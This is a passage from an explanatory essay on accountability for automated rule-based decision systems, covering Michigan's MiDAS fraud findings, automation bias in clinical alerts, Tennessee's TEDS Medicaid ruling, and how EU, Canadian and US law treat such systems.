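The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for 6,872 reversed fraud findings in cases with some staff involvement. In 72 per cent, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, a method the federal labour department later disallowed. In another 15 per cent, the agency reached the claimant and got new information. The second review succeeded largely because it used a different rule or different facts. Some of these claimants may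 still have committed fraud, since the agency reversed the averaged cases unless an employer supplied weekly figures.

Appeals caught few of the errors. They resolved 4,955 cases, about 7 per cent of the total, and nobody appealed in the other 62,784. Many people learned of the accusation after the deadline to appeal had passed.

#### Reluctance as a safeguard

Before MiDAS, agency staff had been slow to accuse people of fraud, which probably protected some innocent people. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff thought fraud findings "too punitive on the claimant".

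CSG suggested that the program propose a decision and an examiner review it, with a manager's approval needed whenever the examiner disagreed. The agency went further and let the program decide on its own. But CSG's design would have been a weak check too, because disagreeing with the program took an examiner more work than agreeing with it.

The agency also had little financial reason to look for false accusations. A state fund that received fraud penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). This doesn't prove that anyone tolerated false accusations for the revenue.

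#### The court cases

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after public criticism. To settle a federal lawsuit, it later agreed to keep several reforms, listed in its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Trained staff would review every potential fraud case, make all reasonable attempts to contact the claimant, and obtain wage records showing which week the wages belong to. The agency would not collect a disputed debt during an appeal. Michigan also passed a law against basing a fraud finding solely on a computer-identified discrepancy.

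Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman and others sued in the state courts in 2015. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, but only for people from whom the agency had collected money, according to the State of Michigan (2022). In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that people can claim damages when the state violates their constitutional right to due process and the law offers no other remedy. No earlier decision had established this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

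The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr reports that about 3,000 people were due to share the settlement, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. By then some of the accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

Nobody at the agency had to pay personally in Cahoo's federal case. An appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors in 2023 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

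### Following wrong advice and dismissing right advice

Reviewers can also fail when they have all the information they need. Some follow a program's wrong advice, a tendency called automation bias. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014), in *Automation bias*, gave 26 British family doctors 20 invented prescribing cases, first without computer advice and then with it. Some of the advice was deliberately wrong. Overall, the advice raised the doctors' accuracy from 50 to 58 per cent, but in 5.2 per cent of all cases, a doctor dropped a correct prescription for a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Because that figure is a share of all cases, including those with correct advice, the rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher. In an earlier review of similar experiments, the same researchers found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

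Doctors who get many warnings have the opposite problem. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of them. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors then judged whether overriding had been reasonable, and the answer depended heavily on the kind of alert:

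| Reason for the alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Allergy | 63–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |
| Older patient | 14–57% |

One study in the review has an even lower figure for kidney alerts, 12 per cent. These ranges are so wide partly because each hospital had its own alerts and each group of researchers used its own criteria.

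A high override rate doesn't by itself show that doctors are careless. Suppose a doctor gets 100 alerts and overrides 90, and 80 per cent of those overrides are appropriate. The doctor has correctly dismissed 72 useless alerts, but has also dismissed 18 sound warnings and heeded at most 10. All five studies that looked at harm found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

People probably accept a program's mistakes more readily when it is usually right, and they are more likely to ignore its good advice when it raises many false alarms. Removing useless alerts should make people less likely to ignore good advice, but it may not help them catch mistakes, because the remaining advice will be right more often and people may check it less. Override rates can also change for reasons outside the rule, as happened with the Mayo Clinic's alert about infection precautions.

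#### Who has to catch the mistake

The clinician can still be legally responsible. In *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, Prictor (2022) analyses a hypothetical Australian case adapted from a real American report. A drug database puts medicines that act as both alpha and beta blockers in a separate category, but a programmer wrongly assumes that it also lists them under beta blockers. As a result, an alert recommends a beta blocker for a patient who already takes one of these medicines after a heart attack. The doctor prescribes it, and the patient dies of an overdose.

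Prictor concludes that an Australian court would probably find the doctor negligent, because such software supports a clinician's judgement rather than replacing it. A claim against the developer would be harder, since the patient's family would first have to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. Doctors must therefore be "on guard against the very system" meant to help them.

The doctor in this case could have checked the patient's medication record and seen the first drug, so the duty has some practical value. But the doctor could not have seen the programmer's assumption or corrected it for the next patient. Making clinicians liable gives them a reason to check each recommendation, but it does less to make developers check their rules.

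### Tennessee's Medicaid system

An appeal has an advantage over both kinds of review, because the person affected often knows a fact missing from the record. Tennessee's Medicaid program, TennCare, weakened this safeguard. In 2019 it introduced an automated eligibility system called TEDS, built by the consulting firm Deloitte. In August 2024, after a trial, a federal judge ruled that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the law against disability discrimination. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, 2024) describes how the failures combined.

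#### Categories the system failed to assess

People can qualify for TennCare through dozens of categories. Three of them cover people who used to receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal payment for people with low incomes who are disabled or elderly. One of the three is for adults who became disabled before age 22 and lost SSI when they began to receive a pension through a parent. TennCare has to ignore the whole pension when it calculates their income. In another category, called Pickle after an amendment to federal law, it ignores only certain cost-of-living increases.

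When TennCare moved Michael Hill's data into its TEDS eligibility system, the conversion put him in the Pickle category instead of the disabled-adult category. TEDS then counted too much of his income, calculated that he was over the limit, and began to end his coverage without detecting that he qualified as a disabled adult. Each calculation followed the rules for the category he had been put in. Hill's sister appealed in May 2019. TennCare wrongly cut off his coverage during the appeal, restored it, and moved him to the right category in April 2020.

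For several months, TEDS did not consistently load the data that would have prompted a check for these categories. Until 2020, staff had to look for some of the data by hand, and they didn't always do so. A similar mistake happened in 2023, when an employee didn't find evidence in the usual place that Patrick Guyton belonged in the disabled-adult category and started to end his coverage. The evidence was elsewhere in the system. Guyton's mother appealed, and he kept his coverage.

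#### Notices without reasons

TEDS also generated the letters telling people they were losing coverage, using if-then rules to add sentences to a template. Every letter stated that TennCare had considered the person for different kinds of coverage. The judge found this misleading because the program had not consistently considered all of them.

More than 179,000 people received a letter that cited a 95-page collection of rules as its legal justification. They could read the rules but could not tell which one TennCare had applied to them. Kimberly Hagan, a TennCare director, admitted at trial that federal law required a specific citation. TennCare had put other changes to the system ahead of fixing this for more than three years.

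#### Appeals without hearings

TennCare's lawyers closed an appeal without a hearing unless it raised what they called a valid factual dispute, meaning the person had to allege a mistake that, if real, would entitle them to coverage. A hearing is pointless if it can't change the result, but people who don't know why they lost coverage can't easily identify the mistake.

Carlissa Caudill, who has advanced lung disease, qualified automatically for TennCare because she received SSI, but TennCare's questionnaire did not ask about SSI. TennCare ended her coverage, asked her to identify its mistake, and closed her appeal when it decided she had not supplied the necessary facts. She went two months without coverage and avoided treatment. TennCare later restored coverage for those months, but she had already missed the treatment.

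DiJuana Davis lost coverage for herself and five children because the new system merged her family with another that had the same case number. TennCare then sent her letters to the wrong address. TennCare couldn't tell which families it had sorted wrongly, so it relied on them to appeal or reapply. But some, like Davis, could not have received the letters explaining how. TennCare did not normally accept a missing letter as a good reason for a late appeal. Davis missed an operation that TennCare had already approved, and later had complications in pregnancy that the operation would have prevented.

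#### Known faults and the missing remedy

TennCare's director, Stephen Smith, attributed the errors to inaccurate data, workers' mistakes or defects in the system, according to the National Center for Law and Economic Justice's *Federal court*. The judge held TennCare responsible for all three. In *Case Explainer*, Grusin and Edwards (2024), who work for one of the organisations that brought the case, quote the judge's finding that TennCare "sat on its hands for months" before repairing faults it knew were ending disabled people's coverage.

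The judge rejected some of the plaintiffs' claims and praised many of TennCare's staff. TEDS can approve applications overnight, which the older systems could not do, and TennCare resolved about 70 per cent of appeals before its lawyers screened them. In 2020 TennCare also began asking the federal agency that pays SSI to confirm that a person had lost SSI before relying on that information. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on TennCare's own record.

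The judge ruled that TennCare had broken the law but left the remedy for later, so the ruling did not itself restore anyone's coverage. Georgetown CCF's *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* explains that the two sides first had to attempt mediation. If it failed, the court would hold a hearing on relief, according to the Tennessee Justice Center. In September 2024, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee clarified in its *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* that the ruling was neither final nor open to appeal.

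### Can rule-based systems be held to account?

These cases seem to contradict a recent argument that rule-based systems are the easiest to hold to account. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) compares four kinds of system by how much of the evidence needed to reconstruct a decision each produces automatically. The evidence falls into six groups, including the facts used, the logic, the thresholds and any human override. Deterministic rules supply five of the six, a mixture of rules and machine learning supplies three, a learned model with human review supplies one, and teams of language-model agents supply none. Solozobov concludes that deterministic systems show "minimal vulnerability" to failures of accountability because their logic is fully specified and it is clear who wrote and deployed them.

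In Michigan, it was unclear who was responsible for MiDAS's errors. FAST Enterprises, which coded the system, argued that it had followed the agency's instructions, and CSG argued that it had only given advice. A federal judge let the claim against both companies continue without deciding whether they were liable. Carr reports that when people challenged the accusations, neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for them. Solozobov also counts a rule's exact pass-or-fail output as evidence about the quality of a decision, but most of MiDAS's exact outputs were wrong.

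But the records that MiDAS kept support part of the argument. In the case of claimant Kristen Mendyk, an agency witness stated that a human examiner had made the fraud findings. In the log, however, the decisive steps were labeled "batch", meaning automatic processing, and had happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency was also able to review more than 60,000 findings years later.

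Solozobov accepts that the score measures what a system's design makes possible, not how well an organisation uses it, and that a wrongful benefit suspension may leave no trace of the error if nobody can appeal. With those qualifications, the paper's modest claim is reasonable: written rules make a decision easier to reconstruct if somebody reviews it. Solozobov designed the checklist and assigned the scores, which don't come from a study of working systems.

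### Policy made in code

A rule in a program can also change public policy without any public procedure, as the American law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008). American law traditionally separates making general rules from deciding individual cases. An agency usually has to publish a draft and invite comments before it makes a general rule, but when it decides one person's case, it has to give that person notice and a chance to be heard.

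Citron argued that automated systems escape the safeguards for both rulemaking and individual decisions. When programmers translate a policy into code, they have to settle questions that the policy leaves open, and they sometimes make mistakes. Their version then applies to everyone, like a new rule, but nobody has published it or invited comments. A person who appeals can at most get their own case corrected. Citron's main example was a Colorado benefits system that asked people whether they were beggars. Its programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the code.

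She proposed that agencies test their systems and make the code public, keep a record of the rules behind each decision, and teach hearing officers that computers make mistakes. She also argued that agencies should not automate a policy that has not been through the required public procedure.

MiDAS fits the argument for public comment. Its rule that treated a failure to reply as fraud affected thousands of people, and its policy of spreading income began as a consultant's recommendation. Public comment might have exposed the problems with both, because lawyers and former claimants would have known how often people fail to answer official mail.

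Publicity has limits, however. Australia's government kept using Robodebt's income averaging for years after critics had explained its flaws. An agency also can't consult the public on every choice a programmer makes. When three trained people encoded the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act, they wrote largely different rules, but most of the differences would not have interested the public. A practical compromise would be to publish the rules with a list of the places where the law was unclear and how the agency interpreted them.

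### Where the law draws its boundary

Neither American court needed to decide whether the program in front of it was AI. The companies in the MiDAS case pointed out that the software used no artificial intelligence, and the judge replied that they had missed the point, because the plaintiffs were complaining about rigid decisions and poor notice. Other legal duties do depend on the kind of technology, or on how much a person contributes to the decision:

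| Law or guidance | What decides whether it applies | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Whether the system infers how to produce its output | Simple fixed rules are outside, but some expert systems are inside |
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Whether a decision with serious effects on a person is based solely on automated processing | Inside |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Whether a federal department uses technology to assist or replace human judgement in an administrative decision | Inside |
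| US guidance on clinical decision support | Whether a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, among other conditions | Often outside |

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Under non-binding guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025, some programs whose rules people wrote still count as AI. The guidelines include systems that reason from knowledge that experts have encoded, such as early expert systems for medical diagnosis, and exclude basic data processing that follows fixed instructions.

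On this reading, MYCIN would probably count as AI because its engine chained rules together to reach a conclusion, but MiDAS probably would not, since it followed fixed logic trees. MiDAS produced tens of thousands of false accusations, while MYCIN never entered routine use, so the definition is a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. It may still make sense for a law designed around the special problems of learning and inference, as long as other laws cover the rest. The amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would not change this definition.

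#### The GDPR and Canada's directive

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to any technology, including rule-based systems. It generally bars organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects by automated means alone, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

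Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation might escape it by having an employee approve each one. European regulators have therefore said that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Michigan's new law has the same weakness, because an employee who applies the old logic trees by hand would arguably satisfy it. The duty to contact the claimant, which the agency accepted in the federal settlement, is a better safeguard because it brings in new facts.

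In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

Canada's directive avoids both definition problems. It lists rule-based systems among the technologies it covers, and it applies whether they replace a human decision-maker or only assist one. Departments must assess a system's likely impact on a four-level scale before using it. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. A revision in June 2025 gave departments until June 2026 to make older systems comply. The directive covers only federal bodies, so it would not apply to a provincial benefits program.

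#### American guidance on clinical decision support

In the United States, software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions in a 2016 law. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. Rule-based software has an advantage here because its developer can display the rule and the facts that triggered it. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted the exemption narrowly and generally expected exempt software to offer a list of options instead of one specific recommendation.

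The FDA relaxed this in January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. This will suit many rule-based alerts, which often have one sensible answer. But the exemption relies on a professional who has the time and information to disagree. In Prictor's example, a doctor who read the displayed rule, "after a heart attack, prescribe a beta blocker if the patient is not taking one", would have found nothing wrong with it, because the error was in the drug list.
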